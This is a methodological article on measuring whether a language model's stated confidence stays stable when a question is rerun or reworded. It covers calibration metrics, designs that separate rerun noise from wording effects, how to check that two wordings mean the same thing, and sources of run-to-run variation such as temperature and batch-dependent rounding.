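# Stability of a language model's stated confidence when one question is repeated and reworded

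## What repeated questioning is meant to measure

Stated confidence is the probability or confidence level that a language model writes in its output, in numbers ("80%") or in words ("fairly sure"). A user can get one without special access by adding a line to the prompt, such as "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)", an example from *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025). Repeated questioning tests stated confidence by putting the same question to the model several times, in identical or equivalent words, and comparing the results.

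Suppose a model answers a question and states 90% confidence, then states 70% when the user rephrases the question. There are at least four possible explanations, and the two numbers alone can't distinguish them. The drop may be chance, because a model usually generates text by drawing each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the original prompt, sent again, might also have produced 70%. The new wording may lower the number every time, even though the question is the same. The answer may have changed along with the confidence, so that the 70% belongs to a different claim. Or the new wording may be harder for the model, so that it gets the question right less often, in which case the user should want a lower number.

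### What the number refers to

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called this kind of report "verbalized probability". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write a confidence level after each answer to an arithmetic problem. Earlier work had mostly used the probability that a model assigns to tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. That probability measures uncertainty about a particular string of words, so if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim itself is nearly certain.

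Stated confidence can mean own-answer confidence, which is the model's stated probability that the answer it has just given is correct, or an event probability, which is its stated probability that a fixed proposition is true. Forecasting questions ask for event probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked their models, for example, whether US consumer prices would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in the March 2026 report. If one run gives 90% for that event and another gives 70%, the two disagree by 20 points. Own-answer confidences can't be compared directly when the answer changes. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with 90% confidence, and then Sydney with 70%, it has left at most 30% for Canberra the second time, so its confidence in Canberra has fallen by at least 60 points.

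An item is one underlying question with one correct answer or outcome, however it is worded. A wording is one way of phrasing an item. A rerun is an independent run of exactly the same prompt under the same settings.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right:

Pr(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that a model that states 75% confidence on many questions is calibrated at that level when 75% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads the user to misread the confidence score, while a score with no discrimination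 carries no information.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The investigator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence c and the result z, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

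Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

For discrimination, researchers commonly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ Pr(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

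Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then states 50% on another 50 and gets 20 right. Each bin is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. Replacing all these confidences with 60%, the model's overall accuracy, would reduce the ECE to 0.

| Stated confidence | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
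| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The flat report has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The problem also occurs in real data. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a constant prediction had the lowest ECE on long answers. The Brier score reveals the problem because it depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a bad Brier score does not show which one is poor.

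Both ECE and the Brier score also depend on how often the model is right. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 on questions where it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 where it is right 90% of the time. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same caution about its own comparison, in which both measures generally fell as models became more capable.

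Hobelsberger and colleagues found that a small Llama model had similar calibration error on two tasks, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on one of them. On grade-school mathematics problems, it was right 65% of the time while its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, for an ECE of 0.335 and an AUROC of 0.548. On trivia questions, the ECE was almost as bad at 0.309, but the AUROC was 0.700, so a user could at least have used the stated confidence to help sort the answers. These figures come from one small model and should not be assumed to hold for current large ones.

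A model's stated confidence can easily be stable without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models (models that write out their working before answering) and found that fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5. High confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers. In the extreme case, a model that states 95% confidence every time, however the question is worded, would pass any test of stability, but its confidence would not help identify which answers are wrong.

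### Log-odds

Differences between percentages mislead near the ends of the scale. Moving from 90% to 99% looks like a smaller step than moving from 70% to 90%, yet it cuts the stated chance of error tenfold, where the other step cuts it to a third. Many studies therefore compare confidences in log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale, 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60. The drop from 90% to 70% in the opening case is a shift of 1.35, smaller than the 2.40 shift from 90% to 99%. A move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, as Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence*, a study of whether models' event probabilities agree with one another.

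Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, and models do write 100%. Before converting the probabilities, Potash raised those below 1% to 1% and lowered those above 99% to 99%. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers lay at or beyond these limits. Potash's conclusions held under other limits, a check worth making in any study that reports shifts in log-odds.

### Why one asking is not enough

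Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. The first always states 90% confidence, while the second states anything from 50% to 90%, averaging around 70%. If each model is asked one question once, both may state 90%, which is 20 points too high. If the question is asked five more times, the second model's average will tend to move towards 70%, while the first's will stay at 90%. Averaging reduces the second model's error because that error comes from noise, but it doesn't reduce the first's, which comes from bias.

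Asking many different questions once each can reveal a model that is overconfident on all of them, because its mean confidence is higher than its mean accuracy. But a model may be consistently overconfident on some questions and consistently underconfident on others. Those errors cancel in the overall mean, and the single answers vary just as a noisy model's would.

Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event and, separately, for the component probabilities from which it can be calculated. The gap between the stated and calculated figures measures how far a model's probabilities contradict each other. When each question was asked in one wording, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked equally inconsistent, with an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds. Potash then asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. The part of the gap that persisted across wordings was 0.11 for GLM (95%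 interval 0 to 0.25) and 0.28 for Gemini (0.10 to 0.40). The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two models is only suggestive, but there is firmer evidence that Gemini's inconsistency persists across wordings. These gaps are contradictions among a model's probabilities, not calibration errors, but both are hard to judge from a single asking for the same reason.

However, Potash asked each wording only once, so what he calls rewording noise combines chance variation between runs with real effects of the wording, and his design cannot separate them. Zhu (2026) states the general rule in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a study cannot isolate a source of variation that it never varied. Repeated samples at one prompt measure the randomness of text generation, but not the effect of wording. In Zhu's example, a model graded short answers, and a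 standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts free of any error. The coefficient therefore measured a property of the answers rather than the model's reliability.

### The grid of items, wordings and reruns

The remedy is to vary everything at once, in a grid: several items, several wordings of each, and several reruns of each wording. Messing (2026) sets out such a design in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. It draws on generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that splits the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Fifty items in five wordings with four reruns make 1,000 calls to the model. For own-answer confidence, each call yields an answer, a verdict on whether the answer is right, and a stated confidence. The confidences for a single item might look like this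 (invented figures, in per cent):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Wording B | 70 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Wording C | 85 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The spread along each row is rerun noise. The wording effect is the difference among the three row means beyond what rerun noise alone would produce. Persistent miscalibration is the gap between confidence and accuracy that remains after averaging over the whole grid. If the model's stated confidence averages 80% on a large set of items and it is right on 60% of them, its confidence is 20 points too high, and asking again will not change that.

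Testing the other two explanations of the opening case requires the model's answers and the verdicts on them, as well as its stated confidence. The answers show whether the model switched from one claim to another, and the verdicts show whether one wording is harder. If the model is right 90% of the time under wordings like A and 70% of the time under wordings like B, then its lower confidence under B is warranted. This check is impossible on a single item for event probabilities, because each event either happens or doesn't, and only once, so their calibration can be measured only across many items.

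How much each dimension of the grid matters has to be measured. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the neglected sources of variation. In the safety benchmark, most of the missing variation came from the choice of grading model, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. When Messing estimated accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the same number of calls over more items and wordings. That result concerns an average over a whole benchmark, though, and someone who wants to know how far to trust the 90% on one question cannot replace reruns with other questions.

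### Test-retest and parallel forms

The two kinds of repetition in the grid come from psychological testing. Rerunning a question corresponds to test-retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same people take the same test twice. Rewording it corresponds to parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. The psychologist Lin (2027) reviews both for research on language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*. Lin illustrates the need for them with a thermometer that cannot establish a fever because it reads 98.6°F, then 103.2°F, then 95.1°F for one healthy person.

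When people are retested, the delay must be long enough for them to forget their first answers but short enough that they are unlikely to have changed. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gives two weeks as a typical interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores as the measure of stability. A language model retains nothing from an earlier call unless the software feeds the earlier text back in, so the question can be repeated immediately. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that retesting a model without memory measures variation in the generation process rather than the stability of a trait over time. A delay can still affect the results, because providers update models without notice.

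The model answers without memory of its earlier replies only if the investigator makes sure of it. When the second question comes in the same conversation, the first number is in the text the model is continuing, and the model may simply copy it. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes the usual precautions: independent runs, no information from earlier runs, and memory features turned off wherever the provider allows it. Lin's workflow article adds response caching as a concern, since software that returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt would make the model's confidence look perfectly stable.

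As in human testing, a model's single responses can vary even when its averages are stable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares repeated items in personality questionnaires given to 50 models. Three items appeared twice in identical prompts, and the two responses matched exactly in 70.5% of cases. A separate set of 35 items recurred across questionnaires, and each model's average response on one occasion correlated at 0.915 with its average on the other. The two figures come from different items and concern personality ratings, so they do not predict how much stated confidence will change.

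Test-retest reliability reflects only random error, so it can stay high even when every score is wrong in the same direction. Lin's review gives the example of a clinical thermometer that returns its maximum reading each time it is put in boiling water. Similarly, a model that states 95% confidence on every question is consistent regardless of how often its answers are correct.

Parallel forms transfer less easily, because someone has to establish that the forms are equivalent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) acknowledges that rewritten test items may differ slightly in meaning, which would change human answers too. People therefore answered both versions, and their consistency served as the baseline for judging the models. A shift in a model's stated confidence between two wordings counts against the model only to the extent that the wordings mean the same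 thing.

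## When two wordings count as the same question

Two wordings count as the same question if they ask about the same proposition, have the same correct answer and give the reader the same information. They don't have to be equally difficult. Some changes to a prompt meet these conditions almost automatically because they don't alter the question itself. Others produce a similar but different question. The table orders the changes from those that preserve the most to those that preserve the least.

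| Change | Same proposition? | Same correct answer? | Same difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response scale | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model answers first |
| Wording of the confidence request | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model answers first |
| Instruction wording | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Reordered answer options | Yes | Yes, under a new letter | Not always |
| Paraphrase of the question | Yes, if accurate | Yes, if accurate | Not always |
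| Translation | Yes, if accurate | Yes, in another language | Depends on the model's command of the language |
| Renamed entities | No | Same or corresponding answer, if the names don't matter | Not always |
| Changed numbers, same structure | No | No, but the same formula gives it | Often not |

Even a change in how the prompt asks for confidence can produce an apparent shift in confidence. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, asked models for their uncertainty both as a number from 0 to 100 and in five categories from "very sure" to "very unsure". A move from 90% to 85% may not show up on a five-step scale, and the investigator has to choose what percentage "sure" stands for. The wording of the request can also change what the number means. If the prompt asks how likely the answer is to be wrong, the investigator has to subtract the reply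 from 100% to get the confidence. If it asks how hard the question is, the reply is a difficulty rating, which Bao and colleagues treat as a separate measure.

Instructions can change which questions a model answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in many equivalent forms. They first used only instructions that asked for an answer, then added one that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Among the questions the models did not get right at first, the share they never answered correctly but sometimes admitted uncertainty about rose from 2% to 32%. If a model stops answering its hardest questions, its accuracy on those it still answers goes up, and its average confidence should too.

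### One problem in six forms

A short arithmetic problem shows what the lower rows of the table mean in practice.

| Form | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker has 3 trays of 12 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 26 |
| Paraphrase | How many rolls does a baker still have after selling 10 from 3 trays that held 12 each? | 26 |
| Translation | Ein Bäcker hat 3 Bleche mit je 12 Brötchen und verkauft 10 Brötchen. Wie viele Brötchen bleiben übrig? | 26 |
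| Renamed entities | A librarian has 3 shelves of 12 books each and lends out 10 books. How many books are left? | 26 |
| Changed numbers | A baker has 37 trays of 48 rolls each and sells 89 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 1,687 |
| Changed meaning | A baker has 3 trays with 12 rolls in all and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 2 |

The first three forms are wordings of one item. The librarian problem asks about a different proposition because it is about books, but it is an isomorphic rewording because it has the same structure (a × b − c) and its answer corresponds to the original's. The version with 37 trays is also an isomorphic rewording, although it is harder to do in one step. The last form is a different problem with a different answer, even though it looks more like the original than the librarian problem does.

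Renaming works here because the answer doesn't depend on bakers or rolls. The answer to a factual question usually does depend on the names in it, so replacing Australia with Brazil in a question about capitals produces a different question. Likewise, an investigator can reword a forecasting question about US inflation, but can't swap in another country or threshold and expect the same probability.

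### Which kind of confidence may change

A model should give an event the same probability under all equivalent wordings, because rewording a question does not change how likely the event is. "Consumer prices will rise by at least 4.0% over the year" and "annual consumer inflation will be 4.0% or higher" describe the same event. If the second version says "below 4.0%" instead, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. A model may break these rules because it handles one wording worse, perhaps one with a double negative, but its answers still contradict each other, and at most one of them can be the best estimate from the information it has.

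Own-answer confidence is about the model's own performance, which can differ between wordings. Let c(w) be the model's average stated confidence under a type of wording w, and a(w) its accuracy under that type of wording. The part of a shift in confidence that accuracy does not explain is

unexplained shift = [c(w₁) − c(w₂)] − [a(w₁) − a(w₂)]

If confidence falls by 20 points between two types of wording while accuracy falls by 8, the remaining 12 points are unexplained. For an event probability, there is no change in accuracy to subtract, so the whole shift in confidence is unexplained.

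A model's stated confidence may rightly differ between two wordings even if it gives the same answer to both. Suppose it answers 26 to a clean version of the baker problem and to one full of typing errors. The evidence for that answer is the model's working, which may go wrong more often when the text is garbled. Someone who saw only the second run would have less reason to trust the 26, so a lower stated confidence would be useful. But anyone who saw both runs should settle on a single probability that 26 is right.

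A model that always stated the same confidence, whether the wording was clean or garbled, could still be calibrated overall, but its stated confidence would not show which answers were more likely to be correct.

### The same puzzle at different difficulties

Long before language models, psychologists established that problems with the same structure can differ greatly in difficulty. Their standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Starting in 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied disguised versions of the three-disk puzzle, in which monsters hold globes. In "Monster Move" problems the monsters pass the globes around, and in "Monster Change" problems they change the globes' sizes.

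| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Shift a disk to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a globe |
| What may move | The smallest disk on its peg | The largest globe its monster holds | Among globes of equal size, the one held by the largest monster |
| Where it may not go | Onto a smaller disk | To a monster holding a larger globe | To the size of a larger monster's globe |

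Every position and legal move in one version has a counterpart in the others. In Monster Move, the globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In Monster Change, the monsters correspond to the disks and the globe sizes to the pegs.

*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that Hayes and Simon found people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on Monster Move. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon studied a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary Tower of Hanoi puzzle with disks and pegs. All the versions have the same possible positions and the same shortest solution, so these can't explain the difference in time.

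Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference in difficulty to working memory. To check a Monster Move rule, a person compares globes that already exist. To check a Monster Change rule, they must first imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another. People spent most of their time making slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules well enough to plan two moves together, they finished in about a minute, whichever version they had, so nearly all the extra time on the harder versions came before that point.

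Later experiments confirmed that presentation affects how hard a problem is. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave people 12 problems in each of three versions through a standardised interface. Monster Move was the hardest, followed by a version about stripping paint, and the ordinary Tower was again the easiest. They explain that people can largely infer the Tower's rules from the display. Only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who manipulated the puzzle directly solved a Monster Change problem in half the time taken by people using paper and pencil.

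These figures are solution times for people, and the explanation depends on the limits of human memory, so they don't predict which version will be harder for a language model. They show that proving two problems structurally identical doesn't establish their relative difficulty, which has to be measured for each kind of solver.

### How much models' accuracy changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for language models by altering the questions in well-known tests without changing their answers. Word-level changes introduced typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding put characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the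 most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

If GPT-5 is right about 9 points less often on the most damaging word-level change, its average confidence in its own answers should fall by about 9 points there too. A test requiring constant confidence would count this drop as a fault. Typical accuracy drops are smaller, because each figure comes from the worst change of its type. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation in whether individual answers were right may be due to chance. Having Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning reduced its average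 accuracy drop under three word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Apart from GPT-5, these models lost little accuracy on paraphrases. They may cope well with rewording, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising the language when it paraphrased them, or that models may do better on text written by a model. If either suggestion is right, model-written paraphrases will understate how much accuracy varies across the wordings people use.

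Averages can hide large changes on single items. Bao and colleagues show a competition algebra problem that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved in its original form. The correct option was E. They then put it in seven other forms:

| Form | Answer extracted |
|---|---|
| Question rephrased | E |
| Equation placed before the question | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
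| Dialogue between two people | None |
| Options set out in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | None |

The model gave the right answer in two forms and the same wrong answer in three. In the other two, the investigators could not extract a valid answer, which may reflect the format of the reply rather than a failure to solve the problem.

Disagreement of this kind was more common on hard problems. In two sets of competition mathematics problems, inconsistency between the seven forms correlated with the share of other models that got the problem wrong (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53). Someone who tests only easy problems may therefore find that wording hardly affects accuracy, and conclude too quickly that the same is true of harder problems.

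Kim and colleagues looked at the reverse case, in which the original wording gets a wrong answer. When they tried about ten variants, using only instructions that asked for an answer, the models got 62% of the questions they had missed right under at least one variant. But among those questions, the median share of paraphrases that led to a right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The variants also included different settings for random text generation, and more attempts give a model more chances to succeed by luck. So a single success under a new wording is weak evidence that the wording is easier, and estimating the accuracy term in the formula above takes many items or many reruns.

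### How to check that the meaning is the same

Human reviewers can read both versions and judge whether they ask the same thing. They are good at noticing that "12 each" has become "12 in all", but they are slow and tend to fill in missing information from common sense, especially if they have just read the original. They also judge meaning rather than difficulty, so a model may still do better on one of two versions they consider equivalent.

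A more formal test is entailment in both directions. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She owns a poodle" entails "she owns a dog", but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. To apply the test to questions, the investigator turns each into a statement with the same answer filled in. The test fails when the program that checks entailment mishandles numbers or negation, or treats an added fact as common knowledge. It also rejects the librarian problem, a legitimate isomorph, because that problem is not about rolls. For isomorphs it is better to generate every version from one formula and compute the answers.

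Requiring both directions guards against the changes in meaning that automatic rewording can cause. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, generate variants by replacing a keyword with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term, or by deleting it, and then splicing together pieces of the results. They acknowledge that the variants may depart from the original meaning, and they give more weight to those that are similar to other variants and lead to similar outputs. This reduces the influence of bad variants, but nearly identical texts can still differ in meaning, as the baker problems with "each" and "in all" do.

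The third option is to have a language model judge the pairs, which is practical even for thousands of them. Romanou and colleagues had a model check 100 examples for each combination of test and type of change. For the four types most likely to damage the meaning, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the cases kept all the crucial information. But the check required only that the correct answer stay the same and that no necessary information be lost, so a paraphrase that added a hint would pass. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases it judged, and if it misread a question when rewriting it, it may have misread it the same way when checking the result.

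A judge that approved every pair would have a 100% approval rate, so a high rate means little unless the judge also rejects pairs whose meanings differ. The investigator should include such pairs, like the two baker problems, as controls. The two wordings in each control should differ by about as many words as those in the genuine rewordings. Otherwise the judge could reject the controls just because they look more different.

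The same controls can test the model whose confidence is being studied, but they have to suit the kind of confidence being measured. If the prompt asks for the probability that 26 rolls are left, that probability should fall sharply when "each" becomes "in all". Own-answer confidence need not change, since 36 − 10 and 12 − 10 are both easy and the model can be equally sure of 26 and of 2, so a control for it has to change how often the model is right.

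### Hard cases

A paraphrase may contain a hint. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city, built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, is the capital of Australia?" have the same answer, but the second rules out the most tempting wrong one. It gives the reader more information, so it fails the definition, and any rise in confidence may be justified. Kim and colleagues tested for hints by comparing the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer A after the paraphrase V and after the original question Q:

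ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

A positive value means that the paraphrase made the correct answer more likely. The values centred near zero both for questions that some variant had rescued and for those that none had, so hints do not explain the difference between the two groups. A single paraphrase's value is harder to interpret because clearer wording can raise the probability just as a hint can, so someone still has to read the paraphrases with high values to check for hints.

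Removing an ambiguity from a question can change how confident a model should be in its answer. "A baker has 3 trays with 12 rolls and sells 10" could mean 12 on each tray or 12 altogether. A model that gives the first reading an 80% chance and is certain of its arithmetic should be 80% confident that 26 is the intended answer. If the question says "each", its confidence should rise to nearly 100%. The ambiguous version has no single correct answer, so it does not belong in the set of equivalent wordings, even if most people would read it the same way.

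Replacing a rare name with a common one does not change the question, provided that both names refer to exactly the same thing. "Acetylsalicylic acid" is the chemical name of aspirin, so a question about its side effects is the same question under either name. A model may know more about the drug as "aspirin" and answer more accurately, in which case its confidence in its answer should rise. But if it gives different probabilities for the same claim about the drug under the two names, it is inconsistent, because it has failed to connect the names or to use what it knows under both. Replacing an obscure chemist with a famous one in a question about birthplaces creates a different question, so the change in confidence would not measure the effect of wording.

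## How confidence varies when the same prompt is run again

Rerun noise, which has to be measured before any wording effect can be, may enter at several stages between the prompt and the number.

### How one prompt produces different numbers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

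p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software draws the next token according to the probabilities the model learned in training. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and at T = 0 the software always takes the top one (greedy decoding). Users can't always set the temperature. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 at the provider's default because the service they used rejected any explicit temperature.

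The confidence number comes from the same process. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on training models to state their confidence, treats the number as one token from a fixed set, such as 0 to 100, where the model assigns each token a probability. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model has a 40% probability of writing "90", 35% of writing "70" and 25% of writing "60". The table shows how temperature changes the confidence it reports.

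| Temperature | "90" | "70" | "60" | Mean report | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 75.5 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 77.5 | 12.2 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90 | 0 |

Halving the temperature hardly reduces the spread here, because the three numbers have similar scores. Setting it to 0 removes the spread, but the model then always writes its most likely number, which is 14.5 points above the average it would give at temperature 1. A model may therefore report the same number every time at temperature 0 even though it was almost as likely to write very different ones.

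Where a provider reveals token probabilities, the investigator can see this spread without any reruns. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, replace the written number with a weighted average of the digits the model might have written:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

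If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 88 + 3.5 = 91.5%. This is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, while the probabilities for the units digit can depend on the tens digit the model has already generated.

This calculation covers only the last step. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it states its confidence, and a different token sampled early on can lead to different reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. If this also holds among reruns of one question, longer runs will tend to end with lower stated confidence. The paper doesn't establish this, because the comparison was across whole benchmarks, where harder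 questions may produce both the longer reasoning and the lower confidence.

### Same answer or different answer

Different working can also lead to a different answer, and the two numbers then refer to different claims. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in 8 runs out of 10, with an average confidence of 90%, and Sydney in the other 2, with an average of 70%. Within each group, the standard deviation is 5 points. The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means:

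total variance = 5² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (90 − 70)² = 25 + 64 = 89

The standard deviation of stated confidence is 9.4 points across all runs, but only 5 points among runs that give the same answer. Pooling runs with different answers therefore nearly doubles the measured variation.

The variance that comes from changes of answer may even be useful, because the model here was less confident when it was wrong. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) measures this as within-question discrimination, the chance that a right response has a higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. A model can lack this and still have excellent discrimination in the ordinary sense. If it states 95% for every answer to an easy question and 5% for every answer to a hard one, a reader can use its confidence to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, but not to choose between two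 answers to the same question.

An investigator can measure how much confidence varies for the same answer by grouping the reruns by answer, as above, or by fixing the answer and regenerating only the text after it.

| What stays fixed | What the model writes again | Noise included |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Working, answer and number | All of it |
| Prompt and answer | Number, with any new working | Reassessment of one answer |
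| Prompt, working and answer | Number only | The final draw |

Showing a model its earlier answer, so that the answer stays fixed, can change the confidence it states. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions and dropped one whose answer was in dispute. DeepSeek Flash was right on 90.9% of the rest, and the confidence it stated alongside its answers had a calibration error of only 0.029. When a second call showed it the same answers and asked for the probability that each was true, its average stated confidence fell to 77.6%. Comparing a first report with a follow-up would mistake the effect of the different request for noise, so follow-ups have to be compared with other follow-ups.

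Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided most of this problem by putting the model's own answer back where the model had first written it and letting the model write only the probability. They used greedy decoding with five open models on four sets of questions. Stated confidence changed by no more than 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations. Repeating the procedure at a higher temperature would show how much of the variation between runs comes from sampling the probability alone.

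Event probabilities need no such sorting, because every run concerns the same proposition, whatever working led to the number.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

The same prompt often gives different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. This happens because computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

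Rounding would not make results differ between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes why the order changes, based on a 2025 explanation by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the chips' routines may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This variation looks random to the user, even if rerunning the whole batch would give identical results.

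These differences are tiny, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, in which thousands of replies diverged at only a small number of token positions. A seed makes the software repeat its random draws, but it does not fix the order of the additions.

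Longer replies are more likely to change when the prompt is run again. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 20-token reply would change in 0.2% of reruns and a 5,000-token reply in about 39%. When the reply is only a number, the stated confidence jumps from 85% to 90% only if those two numbers were almost equally likely. In a long chain of reasoning, one changed word near the start can alter the later steps, the answer and the stated confidence.

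Providers can remove much of this variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some serving software has begun adding numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The number and type of chips and the precision of the arithmetic can also change a reasoning model's output, so the same open model may still give different replies on two machines. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding differences shift the token probabilities, so they may affect results at higher temperatures too.

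### How large the variation is

In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of events in 2025, such as rain in England on a random day or Greece leaving the European Union. The models had to reply with only a number, and each received identical prompts five times at temperature 1. The larger models' answers varied less. Variance was largest for events where the average answer was near the middle of the scale and smallest where it was near 0 or 1.

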